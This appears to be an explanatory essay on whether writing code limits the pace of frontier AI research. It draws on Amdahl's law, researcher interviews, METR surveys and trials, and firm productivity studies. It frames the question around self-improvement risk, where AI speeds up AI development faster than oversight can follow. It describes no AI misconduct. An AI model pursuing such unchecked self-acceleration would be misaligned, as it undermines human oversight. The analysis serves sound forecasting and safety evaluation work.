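# Whether coding is the bottleneck in frontier AI research

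## What limits AI research, and what a bottleneck is

Frontier AI research is the search for ways to improve the most capable AI systems. It takes people's time, a great deal of computing power, and some skill at guessing what will work. Much of that time has traditionally gone into writing software, and AI systems now do a large part of that job. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's own model, had written more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026. Whether research speeds up to match depends on whether writing code was holding it back.

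The answer matters for safety, because companies and outside evaluators have treated rising coding scores as a warning of self-improvement risk, the danger that AI speeds up AI development faster than safeguards and oversight can follow. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) described the ability to complete software tasks without human help as a key component of one of the company's risk levels. Two years later, Anthropic cited near-perfect scores on a coding test as evidence of progress towards AI that builds its own successors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that most existing tests of AI's ability to do AI research cover software engineering and leave out work such as coming up with and ranking research ideas.

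Reading the scores this way makes sense only if code is in short supply. If something else mostly limits research, a model could write flawless programs and barely change the pace of progress. The scores could also understate a system's effect, since an AI system that was unusually good at choosing experiments might speed research up a lot without any jump in its coding scores.

SWE-bench Verified is the best known of these software-engineering benchmarks, which are sets of programming tasks scored by whether the code passes tests. It has 500 problems, all checked by engineers, taken from real issues in 12 open-source Python projects. The model sees the issue and the unfixed code, writes a change, and succeeds only if the code then passes every hidden test. OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on it because many of the problems that models kept failing had faulty tests, and models had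 seen some of the answers in training (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

### One idea's path through a company

Suppose a researcher wants to change a language model's attention mechanism, the part that relates each word of a text to the others. Attention needs more computing power as texts grow longer. A "sparse" version, which links each word to only some of the others, needs less computing power but may be somewhat less accurate.

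Somebody has to decide that this idea deserves the next few weeks, ahead of a dozen others. That takes research judgment, which is skill at choosing problems and experiments and at interpreting the results. Researchers often call it research taste. The team then has to design the experiment, choosing which sparse patterns to try, how large a model to use, and what to compare it against. If the new version gets more training data than the old one, the results won't show whether the idea works.

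Next, the researcher or an AI agent writes the code and gets it to work, which can be slow. One of the eight researchers interviewed for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention. Another said that a program that runs smoothly but gives mathematically wrong results is much harder to fix than one that crashes, because a crash leaves an error message to work from.

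The finished code needs chips to run on, and other teams want the same chips. Experiment compute is the computing power used to test research ideas. Training compute goes into training a model that the company will use or release, and serving customers takes additional compute. Experiment compute is expensive enough to affect what a company can try. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts it as a substantial share of the cost of frontier AI research and development.

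A small run may only require starting the program. For a large run, researchers have to spread the work over many machines and watch for signs of failure. Chan and colleagues describe this as tricky work that relies on rules of thumb and interventions during the run.

Then the results come back, and the sparse model has done slightly worse. The idea may be bad, the settings may be wrong, or there may be an unnoticed bug. One of Owen's interviewees raised this problem about AI coders, asking whether, if an agent tries a published method and reports failure, the researcher should give up on the method or suspect the agent. Unreliable code therefore takes time to repair and also makes results harder to believe.

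If the small test goes well, the team repeats it on a bigger model, because methods can behave differently at different sizes. An interviewee in the same study mentioned training methods that had never worked on small models but now work on large ones, so small tests alone would have ruled them out. Each larger test uses more compute. An idea that still works on bigger models goes into the run that trains the company's next model.

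Experiment turnaround is the time from deciding on an experiment to having a usable result. Faster coding shortens part of that time, but not the wait for chips or the run itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides the whole process into six phases, taken from the research group Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Code falls mainly under "build". The company adds that a failure at any point can hold up the entire loop.

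### Three meanings of "coding is the bottleneck"

People who call coding the bottleneck can mean different things. Some mean that it takes up most of a researcher's working hours. Others mean that more coding would speed up progress more than an increase in any other input. Still others mean that nothing else can proceed without it.

For self-improvement risk, the relevant bottleneck is the research input that would speed progress most if it increased while the others stayed fixed. The bottleneck can change as the inputs change. For example, a company that buys many more chips may run out of good ideas for using them.

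Working hours are much easier to measure than effects on progress, but an activity can take up most of a team's hours without being the bottleneck. Suppose a team spends 70% of its hours on code and gets 30 experiments ready each week, but has only enough chips to run 20. If a new tool doubles the speed of coding, the queue gets longer, but the team still runs 20 experiments a week because chips are the bottleneck. The team does gain something, since it can pick the best 20 from a longer list, but how much it gains depends on how well it picks.

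A task can also take very few hours and still matter a lot. If better judgment raises the share of the team's ideas that work from one in ten to one in five, each success takes half as much code, compute and waiting. Accounts from Owen's interviewees suggested that forming hypotheses is quick and that coding and debugging are slow, but that both are vital to the work.

The hours researchers spend on a task are still some evidence of how much speeding it up would help. If researchers divide their time sensibly, the last hour they spend on code does about as much good as the last hour they spend on anything else, so speeding up a task that takes many hours frees up a lot of useful time. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, relies on a similar assumption but calls it somewhat dubious, because convenience, enjoyment and company policy also affect how people spend their days. Even where the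 assumption holds, it only helps compare different uses of people's time and doesn't account for chips.

Almost every experiment needs code, but it also needs compute and someone to choose what to run. A company can have plenty of something it needs, so the need for code does not show that code is the bottleneck.

### Amdahl's law

How much would faster coding help if the rest of the work stayed as it was? The standard first answer is a formula named after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, who made the underlying argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. Let s be the share of time spent coding and k the number of times faster that coding gets. Then:

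speedup = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

The denominator is the project's new length as a share of its old length. Coding shrinks from s to s/k, and everything else still takes 1 − s.

If a project takes 100 days and 40 of them go on coding, then s = 0.4. If coding becomes ten times faster, those 40 days become 4 and the project takes 64 days, a speedup of about 1.56 times. If coding took no time at all, the project would take 60 days, only four fewer, for a speedup of about 1.67 times.

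| Share of time spent coding (s) | Coding 2 times faster | Coding 10 times faster | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5.00 |

The maximum speedup depends heavily on s. Kwa uses one half, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable for researchers before AI took over coding, which would cap the speedup at two. But that is a share of working hours, and an idea being developed at a company also spends time waiting while nobody works on it. Suppose a series of experiments, each of which depends on the result of the last, spends half its calendar time in queues and runs. If coding fills 40% of the working hours, it fills only 20% of the calendar time, so even instant coding would make the series just 1.25 times faster. Researchers can start a second project while they wait, so the waiting reduces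 a team's total output less than it slows any single project.

The formula also helps distinguish three figures that people often confuse. "Coding is ten times faster" describes one task. Labour uplift is how many times faster people would have to work without AI to match what they achieve with it. In the 100-day project, it would be about 1.56 if every day were a working day. Research acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities or algorithms improve than they did in a stated earlier period. It depends on compute as well as labour, so it can be lower than labour uplift, or higher if compute has grown since then. Kwa can therefore estimate that Anthropic's researchers had more than doubled their effective output and still accept the company's statement that AI had sped up its overall progress by much less than a factor of two.

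Companies already see work piling up at the steps that have not sped up. At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck once engineers began producing much more code. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

Amdahl's law matters more as the hoped-for speedup grows. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman (2025) used it to argue against *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast in which AI eventually multiplies the pace of research by hundreds of times or more. Building a model also involves cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety, and some of these jobs will take longer to automate than others. An example in the discussion below the essay has 200 such activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI doesn't help with ten of them, at least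 1% of the work gets no faster, so research as a whole can speed up at most 100 times. That limit still allows research to double in speed, but it is a serious obstacle to the extreme speedups some people expect from coding ability alone.

### When cheap code changes the work

Amdahl's law is exact for a fixed mix of tasks, but people change the mix when one task becomes faster. Before coding agents, a researcher who wondered whether the sparse-attention result depended on one particular setting might not have checked, because the check would have taken three days of programming. If an agent reduces that to half an hour, it becomes worth running the check and twenty others like it.

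METR (2026), in a note on task substitution, gives the example of an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing code changes, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time a code change takes. The original four documents and four code changes now take six hours, a speedup of 1.33 times, as Amdahl's law predicts. But the engineer still works eight hours and now produces four documents and eight code changes, which would have taken twelve hours without AI. Measured on this new mix of work, the speedup is 1.5 times. The gain in value lies between the two speedups, provided that people know what AI speeds up and choose their tasks well. If code changes become five times faster instead, the two speedups are 1.67 and 3 times, and the gain in value is 2.24 times under one simple assumption about how the two kinds of work combine.

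So the 1.67 in the 100-day project is a ceiling for the old list of tasks, and the value of a researcher's work could rise by more. There is good reason to think the mix of tasks has changed. Kwa calculates that even instant coding could at most double the amount of code if code and other work were useful only in fixed proportions and coding began at half of all working time. Anthropic reported about eight times as much merged code per engineer per day as before 2025. The company concedes that lines of code exaggerate real output, but they would have to exaggerate it fourfold to be consistent with Kwa's limit.

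Much of the extra code may have little value. METR's staff use the term "Cadillac task" for something a person does only because AI has made it easy, and Kwa gives examples from their own office, such as a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks. In a separate survey of AI use, METR (2026) distinguished gains in speed from gains in value because extra tasks that were never worth prioritising can inflate the figure for speed.

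Choosing better experiments could also speed up research beyond Amdahl's limit, because the formula counts time and ignores how much researchers learn from each experiment. *AI 2027* gives the example of an imaginary AI that is superb at selecting experiments but can't help carry them out. Even if carrying them out had taken half of researchers' time, it argues, progress could more than double. Newman replied that research has too many separate parts for one of them to make up for all the rest, and that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill that AI will likely gain long after it can code them. If Newman is right about the order, coding scores will rise well before AI can speed up research in this way.

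Easier coding may still help researchers indirectly to choose which large experiment to run, since a batch of small experiments can show which one is most promising, but the small experiments need chips too. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026 as the use of coding agents spread. The company's supply of compute had also grown significantly, so it is unclear from this record how much of the rise came from easier coding.

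What economists call the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, more of one input is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes. The higher the elasticity between code and compute, the more extra code can make up for scarce compute. This elasticity depends largely on how often results from small models, which need less compute, still hold in large ones.

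## What researchers say in interviews

People who build frontier models know from daily experience whether writing code, waiting for chips or deciding which ideas are worth trying slows their work most. Companies publish little about this, so much of the early evidence comes from interviews with their researchers. Three interview studies came out between August 2024 and March 2026, and a few researchers have also discussed the question on the record.

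### Where the hours went in 2024

Epoch AI interviewed eight researchers for about an hour each in a study funded by the UK's AI Safety Institute. According to Owen's full report, *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), three worked or had recently worked at large AI companies, two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students and one was at a start-up. Only half had helped to develop large language models at frontier companies or leading open-source ones.

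All eight participants described engineering and debugging as slow, and six stressed the importance of planning and choosing hypotheses, which take less time. One participant estimated that debugging takes about 70% of coding time, counting everything after the program first fails to work. These proportions are rough because Owen didn't time anyone's work, and because forming a hypothesis is hard to separate from reading papers or designing an experiment.

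Owen then asked what AI would automate over the next five years. Everyone expected coding and debugging to be automated before forming hypotheses or interpreting results, but they disagreed about how far automation would go. Two expected agents that could carry out whole experiments from a plain-language description. Four expected better assistants that would fully automate few tasks, and two expected little effect on research. One of the pessimists thought that an assistant working alongside a person could raise productivity by at most 20 to 50%.

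The most useful answers about bottlenecks came when Owen showed participants two test tasks that evaluators were developing. In one, an agent has to replace the attention mechanism in an existing model with a sparse version, train the model a little further and measure how well it performs. In the other, the agent has to find and fix a timing error in code that runs on Nvidia chips. Owen asked what it would mean for AI research if agents could do such work unaided.

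Five of the eight researchers interviewed expected research to speed up significantly with agents that could implement and run well-defined experiments, and six expected the same from agents that could debug. One said that an agent that could implement and run experiments would automate 60% of their time. Another thought it would save hours or days in a project of several months.

By Amdahl's law, automating 60% of someone's hours makes their work up to 2.5 times faster, while saving five days in a hundred makes it only about 1.05 times faster. Part of the gap between the two answers comes from differences in people's jobs, since the participant who said 60% was the one who had spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention. The sceptic also objected more generally that in work nobody has done before, researchers find out which decisions are involved by writing the code, and knowing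 those decisions helps when something goes wrong later. If so, handing the code to an agent saves time but may leave the researcher with a weaker grasp of the results.

These interviews are evidence that coding was more than a minor part of research, since most participants expected to get much more done if an agent took over their implementation work. But they were estimating savings in their own hours. Owen cautions that the effect on whole projects is unclear, because compute may run short and doing more of the same tasks may bring diminishing returns.

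Three participants did raise compute, but they were mainly worried about the chips that the agents themselves would need. They suggested that if automated research took a lot of computing power, companies might prefer to use it for experiments and larger models. People's jobs also affected what they noticed here. The two who worked directly on large experiments described running them as a serious challenge, while those who ran small ones barely mentioned this as a separate task. One of the two kept a spreadsheet by hand to organise the training jobs.

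Six of the eight researchers Owen interviewed doubted that AI would soon be able to do such tasks unaided. Coding agents have since improved much faster than most of the group expected. At Anthropic, Claude now writes most of the code, and engineers direct and review its work. Researchers can therefore now check the forecast that capable agents would save them a lot of time.

### Nine hundred times more thinking

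*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, reports interviews about a much bigger change than code becoming easy to produce. In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine replacing each person at their company with 30 AI copies. Each copy would have that person's skills and think 30 times as fast, so the company would have 30 × 30 = 900 times as much cognitive labour.

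Besides writing code, the copies could design experiments, study the results and decide what to do next. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate. The copies would run on additional chips, so they would not create the competition for compute that worried three of Owen's participants. The scenario is therefore close to a test of how fast research could go if thinking were almost unlimited and only experiment compute stayed scarce.

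Each participant began with a real project that had lasted at least a month and estimated how long it would have taken in this scenario. The interviewers then asked how quickly the company would make three, ten or thirty years of normal overall AI progress. They also asked how much particular improvements to experiments would help. In the table, every number is a multiple of normal speed, and the years in brackets show how much normal progress the estimate covers. The last three columns cover only the experimental part of a project.

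| Researcher | Overall AI progress | No bugs in experiments | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 (3 years), 2–2.5 (10 years), 3 (30 years) | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 3.3 (5 years) | 1.5–2 | Less than removing bugs | More than removing bugs |
| 3 | 20 (60 years) | 2–5 | 2–4 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 (3 years), 2.5–3.3 (10 years) | 2–5 | 2–5 | "Massively" faster |
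| 5 | 3 (3 years), 5–10 (10 years) | 1.05 | 1.1–1.15 | 1.15–1.2 |

Forethought summarises the estimates for overall progress as 2 to 20 times faster, although Researcher 1 expected only 1.5 times faster over the first three years' worth of progress. Even the highest estimate is one forty-fifth of the increase in labour. Automating coding alone would presumably speed up progress less, since the copies in the scenario also take over all the other thinking.

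Most participants said they expected such a large shortfall because of the time experiments take to run. One said their experiments already had to queue for compute, so extra labour would not bring an enormous speedup. Another could list many promising changes to models, data and training settings, but needed compute to test each one.

The speedup might also fade. Researcher 4 expected three years' worth of progress in 0.3 years but ten years' worth in three or four, so the last seven years' worth would come at only about two to two and a half times the normal pace. One participant thought companies would use up the easy improvements and then see diminishing returns unless they had more compute. Another expected the opposite, reasoning that a discovery as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was likely within three to ten years and that abundant thinking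 would greatly speed up the exploratory work leading to it.

More thinking could make up for scarce chips, for example by reducing the number of wasted experiments. One participant described a kind of bug in which a researcher misunderstands a question, runs an experiment and only then sees that the question was misguided. The participant expected large savings from avoiding such mistakes. AI copies could also watch every run, stop the hopeless ones early and analyse results as they came in.

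Choosing better experiments could also help, but participants disagreed about how much. One suspected that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so the copies could gain a lot by picking more of those few. Another thought that competent researchers already choose nearly as well as anyone could, and that random variation in results limits further improvement. The table shows the same split between Researchers 1 and 5, who expected modest gains from each improvement, and Researchers 3 and 4, who expected experiments to go several times faster.

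Participants also discussed running more experiments on small models. They said that coding time usually limits these experiments, because researchers have to write the experiment and build whatever new feature it tests. Much faster coding would let a company try many more ideas cheaply, they said. Large experiments would benefit less, because researchers have usually removed most of the bugs at a small scale and compute is their main bottleneck.

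Results from small models do not always carry over to larger ones. One participant gave the example of training with human feedback, which works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. Testing on the smallest model that still produces a useful result would help, but someone has to judge which model that is.

Some kinds of research need few chips at any scale. One participant gave the examples of better prompts and scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further for a particular purpose, also uses a fairly small share of compute. This participant thought a shortage of skilled people limited it more than a shortage of chips. Companies could improve models considerably in these areas without waiting for large experiments.

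### Ten times more compute

In March 2024, Dwarkesh Patel asked Sholto Douglas on the Dwarkesh Podcast how much more effective he would be with ten times as many chips for experiments. Douglas, who worked mostly on making Google's Gemini models run efficiently, guessed that the Gemini programme would be "maybe five times faster". Patel took this to mean an elasticity of 0.5, but the correct figure is about 0.7.

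Elasticity here measures how strongly the speed of research responds to compute. It is a different quantity from the elasticity of substitution. If ε is the elasticity and it stays constant, multiplying compute by 10 multiplies speed by 10 to the power ε. Douglas's guess then gives:

5 = 10^ε, so ε = log 5 / log 10 ≈ 0.70

With an elasticity of 0.5, ten times the compute would make research only about 3.2 times faster. With 0.7, doubling compute makes it about 1.6 times faster. Douglas was guessing, so the second decimal place of the elasticity means little. If he had said that ten times the compute would make research four times faster, the elasticity would be 0.6.

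The same calculation for Forethought's scenario gives a much weaker response to labour. A speedup of 1.5 times from 900 times the labour implies an elasticity of about 0.06, and a speedup of 20 times implies about 0.44. The comparison favours compute, but the estimates are not directly comparable. The first tenfold increase in labour would probably help more than later ones, whereas Forethought's figures average over all of them and come from different people, who were imagining a much stranger situation.

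Douglas said directly that engineering limited the work less than compute and taste did. Researchers have long lists of ideas, and the hard part is deciding with poor information which to pursue, and then working out why something failed.

Douglas also asked why, if engineering were what Gemini lacked, it was so hard to expand the research team when Google could in principle draw on its huge workforce. A shortage of compute is one possible answer, and the difficulty of adding people is another. New people have to learn the code and coordinate with everyone else, and one of Forethought's participants noted that adding engineers can slow a project down when they all have to review one another's work. AI agents may avoid some of these problems. Douglas expected them to become easier to bring up to speed than people, which would make them more useful than many new colleagues.

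Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher on the same episode, disagreed about his own field, interpretability, which studies what happens inside AI models. His team had more ideas than it could test, and wanted to keep hiring engineers because engineering was a big bottleneck. Bricken also expected faster engineering to lead to more experiments. Douglas also saw value in speed, and said that the best researchers stood out by how quickly they could try things on small models. That fits what Forethought heard about small experiments, which take less time when coding is faster.

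Patel then asked why Google doesn't take chips from its big training runs if chips for experiments are so valuable. Douglas replied that big runs also produce information. A team that ran only small tests might keep improving its methods in a direction that stops working at full size. Big training runs are therefore partly experiments themselves, so moving chips from them to smaller experiments helps research less than it appears to.

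### Obstacles to automated research

The largest of these studies, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Raymond Douglas and Krueger, 2026), reports on 25 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each, held in August and September 2025. By then coding agents were much better, and the interviewers were more interested in what would come after them. Seven participants worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

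The interviewers asked how AI might automate AI research, what could get in the way and what the risks were. The obstacles that interviewees named may not be what slows research down now. Someone who named compute, for example, may have been thinking of the chips that future automated researchers would need. The answers are therefore weaker evidence about current bottlenecks than Douglas's remark, though the sample is much bigger.

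Participants mentioned compute as a limiting factor in 11 of the 25 interviews and data in five. Some saw compute as an engineering problem that companies would solve by building more, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth. One company researcher said human time was a very important current constraint, but expected it to disappear once models could reliably judge their own answers. On this view, labour does hold research back, but AI would need judgment as well as coding ability to replace it.

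Fifteen participants distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them said that AI can already produce plenty of ideas, and that the difficulty is telling the good ones from the bad. A PhD student said this might stay difficult because only a few ideas matter enormously and most are mediocre, even experts with decades of experience struggle to spot those few, and machine-learning models tend to learn what is typical in their data.

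Participants named coding more often than any other milestone, in eight interviews. Seventeen participants described a path on which AI first helps with programming, then works more independently and eventually makes discoveries. One company researcher thought that a model really good at coding would already be almost good enough at machine-learning research. A professor in China said that a model able to write 10,000 correct lines of code could rewrite most of PyTorch, a software library for building AI models.

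These participants mostly treated coding ability as a sign of what AI would be able to do next, which it could be even if compute or judgment is the bottleneck. If the training that makes a model better at coding also makes it better at research, coding scores could give useful warning of gains in research ability, even at a company with far more code than it needs. The participants who expected AI's ability to come up with ideas to lag well behind its ability to execute them would trust that warning less.

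Researchers at frontier companies mostly expected steady improvements to be enough for AI to do research. Academics were more divided. Several saw obstacles that would take new concepts to overcome, but one professor saw nothing to stop AI from doing the work of a PhD student.

Field and colleagues heard several explanations. Company researchers had watched models improve from inside the companies, and one recalled earlier objections that had proved false. They also discussed self-improving AI at work, and their managers encouraged it. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, where researchers who raise the subject risk looking like cranks. However, people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and sceptics pointed out that companies have investors to impress.

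The company researchers and the academics both had reasons to lean the way they did. Agents have since taken over coding quickly, which supports the company researchers' view, at least on coding. It is weaker evidence about research judgment, where the academics more often expected trouble.

### How much weight interviews can bear

The three studies cover 38 interviews, and none used a random sample. Epoch AI and Forethought recruited partly or entirely through people they knew. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed about one in seven, many of whom had published on the subject or been recommended by earlier participants. Forethought thinks its five participants best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress over the next decade. They still expected compute to hold research back, which is more interesting because people with that outlook had less reason to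 look for obstacles.

Counts of how many participants mentioned a topic are especially unreliable. Compute came up in 11 of 25 interviews, but the other 14 participants did not necessarily think chips were plentiful. One researcher devised the categories for that study after reading the transcripts, and nobody independently checked the sorting. Claude sorted the participants' positions for the charts comparing company and academic views.

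Hypothetical questions add further uncertainty because nobody has experience of a company with 900 times as much thinking, and the estimates vary accordingly. Researcher 3 thought that a real eight-month project would take three or four weeks in that scenario, but might take as little as two days. Forethought's interviewers also read out possible ways around the compute shortage to participants who had brought it up, which may have led them to suggest gains they would not otherwise have thought of. One participant was glad to hear that others saw compute as a bottleneck, because runaway progress from software alone sounded terrifying. At least some participants seem to have learned what others had answered and to have wanted a particular answer to be true.

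Secrecy also limits what researchers can say in interviews. Forethought's interviewer promised not to ask for details of anyone's current work, which rules out the most useful facts, such as how long experiments wait for chips and how many finished programs are never run. Even evaluators with access to a company cannot always publish what they learn. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic drew on interviews with staff, but Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, according to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026).

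Interviews are better for learning how the work fits together than for measuring it. A survey question about the biggest bottleneck would probably have missed the difference between small and large experiments, or that a big training run is partly an experiment. Nearly all of Owen's participants thought that planning and interpretation would be harder to automate than code, and their agreement is more informative because they had very different expectations of AI.

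The age of these answers is a bigger problem than any flaw in the methods. In March 2024 Bricken could get Claude to write only small modules. When Douglas returned to the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2025, Patel recalled an earlier explanation that agents couldn't work alone for long because they weren't reliable enough. Douglas said that, in retrospect, this was probably not what limited them. If a researcher close to the work revised that view within about 14 months, opinions from 2024 about how much coding slows research need rechecking too. Since then, easier coding should have removed some of the delay in small experiments and left more of them waiting for chips or for someone to interpret them.

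More recently, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, made a similar point to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. He said that a model can write far more code than a person without making that person 100 times more productive, and that research still gets stuck where models have worse judgment or cannot check their own work well enough. Patel had asked for the most likely technical reason why superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036, so the question invited an answer about obstacles. A speedup well short of 100 times could still be very large.

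## Staff surveys and trials of how much AI speeds up work

Published estimates of how much AI speeds up technical work, from both surveys and timed trials, range from a 19% slowdown to a fourfold gain. Better tools explain some of that spread, since coding agents improved greatly between early 2025 and spring 2026. The studies also differ in whether they measured the time a task takes, the amount of code, the amount of finished software, or the overall value of someone's work. If coding is the main bottleneck, large gains in task speed and the amount of code should lead to large gains in finished work and its value.

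### Speed and value in METR's survey

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average they had programmed for 12 years but had used coding agents for only seven months.

To measure speed, respondents estimated how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. Three other questions were about value, which METR defined as whatever respondents, their teams or their leadership would find valuable. Respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's. They also estimated how many equally skilled copies of themselves, working without AI, a team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they could have produced without AI.

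The median gain in speed was 3 times. The median gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question.

Both figures can be right. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week building a website with AI, when the same website would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The rest of the week's work takes as long as it always did. The gain in speed is then:

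0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9

The academic can truthfully report working 3.9 times faster, even though the website may have added almost nothing to their research and they would never have spent three weeks on it without AI.

People with coding agents tend to do more of the work that agents do well. If a shortage of that work had been holding them back, the extra work should have been nearly as valuable as the work they were already doing, and value should have risen almost as fast as speed. The survey suggests that a good part of the extra work was less valuable. METR had expected an even wider gap between the increases in speed and value.

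Still, a gain of 1.4 to 2 times is large. Under Amdahl's law, someone who used to spend half their time on code could gain at most a factor of 2 if their mix of tasks stayed the same. The answers are therefore consistent with coding having been a serious constraint on many respondents. They are weaker evidence about the respondents' organisations, because respondents judged only their own work and not, for example, the queue for chips.

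The sample was not representative. METR found respondents through GitHub, university directories, X and its own staff's contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. It paid about 70% of the participants, an average of $200 each.

Some answers were also inconsistent with each other. Adding people to a project usually helps less than giving one person more time, so METR expected the number of copies to be higher than the number of months, but it found no clear difference. Respondents may have had a general sense of how useful AI was and given a similar number whatever the question.

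METR examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results of the work in two cases, and was confident that both people had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest value figures of any group. They may have become more realistic after seeing the organisation's earlier research on exaggerated estimates, they may have overcorrected, or AI may help less with their kind of work. METR leans weakly towards the view that they became more realistic.

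Respondents also used one of the value questions to estimate their gains in other years. The median estimate was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times. METR was running a controlled trial in early 2025, so its results can be compared with the March 2025 estimate.

### Timing developers with and without AI

In that trial, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers believed AI had saved them time, and on average they overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points.

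The survey respondents who recalled a gain of 1.3 times in March 2025 had different jobs from the developers in the trial and were not the same people, so the trial does not prove them wrong. But METR points out that their figure is close to the gain the trial's developers believed they were getting at the time, when they had in fact slowed down.

The tools have changed so much that the early result is now useful mainly as a warning about self-reports. METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they no longer trusted this design to measure the current effect of AI.

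With AI, returning developers took about 18% less time (a speedup of about 1.22 times) and new recruits about 4% less (about 1.04 times). The interval runs from 38% less time to 9% more for returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for new recruits, so both results are consistent with AI having no effect.

The true gain was probably larger, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without, so the data left out tasks with a tenfold gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made it harder to persuade people to give up AI.

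Other problems arose after the random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. Others found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR concludes that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the trial is only very weak evidence about how much more.

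*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, estimated a speedup of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had predicted would go much faster with AI. The developers' predictions therefore had some value, but the gains were still small. The reanalysis doesn't include tasks that developers never submitted, so it can't determine how much their omission affected the results.

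Even at the favourable end of the interval, returning developers worked only about 1.6 times as fast with AI, well below the survey's threefold gain in speed. The survey came later, and its respondents could count tasks they took on only because of AI. Developers in the trial had to list each task knowing they might have to do it without AI, which probably kept out many low-value tasks. The trial's figures are therefore closer to gains in value than the survey's answers about speed are, but they miss some of the work where AI helps most.

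### From more code to more software

An earlier, larger randomised trial covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), it found an average productivity gain of 26%, mostly among junior developers. Senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing measurable, much like the experienced developers in METR's first trial. Frontier AI companies employ many such developers, but the tools used in both trials are now out of date.

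Coding agents have since spread widely. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers in early 2026, when the company was introducing Claude Code and a similar tool from GitHub. Engineers who adopted the agents merged about 24% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) into the shared code than they otherwise would have. The gain lasted through the four months of the study, so early enthusiasm alone does not explain it. Savelieva notes that the number of merged pull requests is not the same as their value.

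Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of coding, project tasks and meetings at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 to compare firms that adopted AI early with those that adopted it later or not at all. After firms adopted coding agents, they produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests. But Chen and Stratton found no significant rise in the number of completed tasks or projects, and their estimates rule out an increase in output of more than 12%.

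Code review explains the shortfall better than a shift to fewer but bigger tasks. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes for revision. Chen and Stratton also used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and found no sign that tasks had grown. These findings assume that early and late adopters would otherwise have developed in similar ways, but they cover far more of the production process than a count of pull requests does.

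Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang also found that releases grew less than coding activity. Developers with AI tools increased their coding activity by up to 180%, but started only 50% more projects and made 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). More apps reached the popular app stores, but without a matching rise in downloads or user reviews.

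In both studies, coding was not the only thing limiting output, and the extra code piled up at later steps that people had to do. AI research has different later steps. A researcher can throw away the code for a small experiment once the result is in, so it may need less review than code that customers will use. But the experiment needs chips, which matter much less for an ordinary app. The loss at AI companies may therefore differ in size from the loss at software firms. It could be smaller for experiments that need few chips and larger for those that need many.

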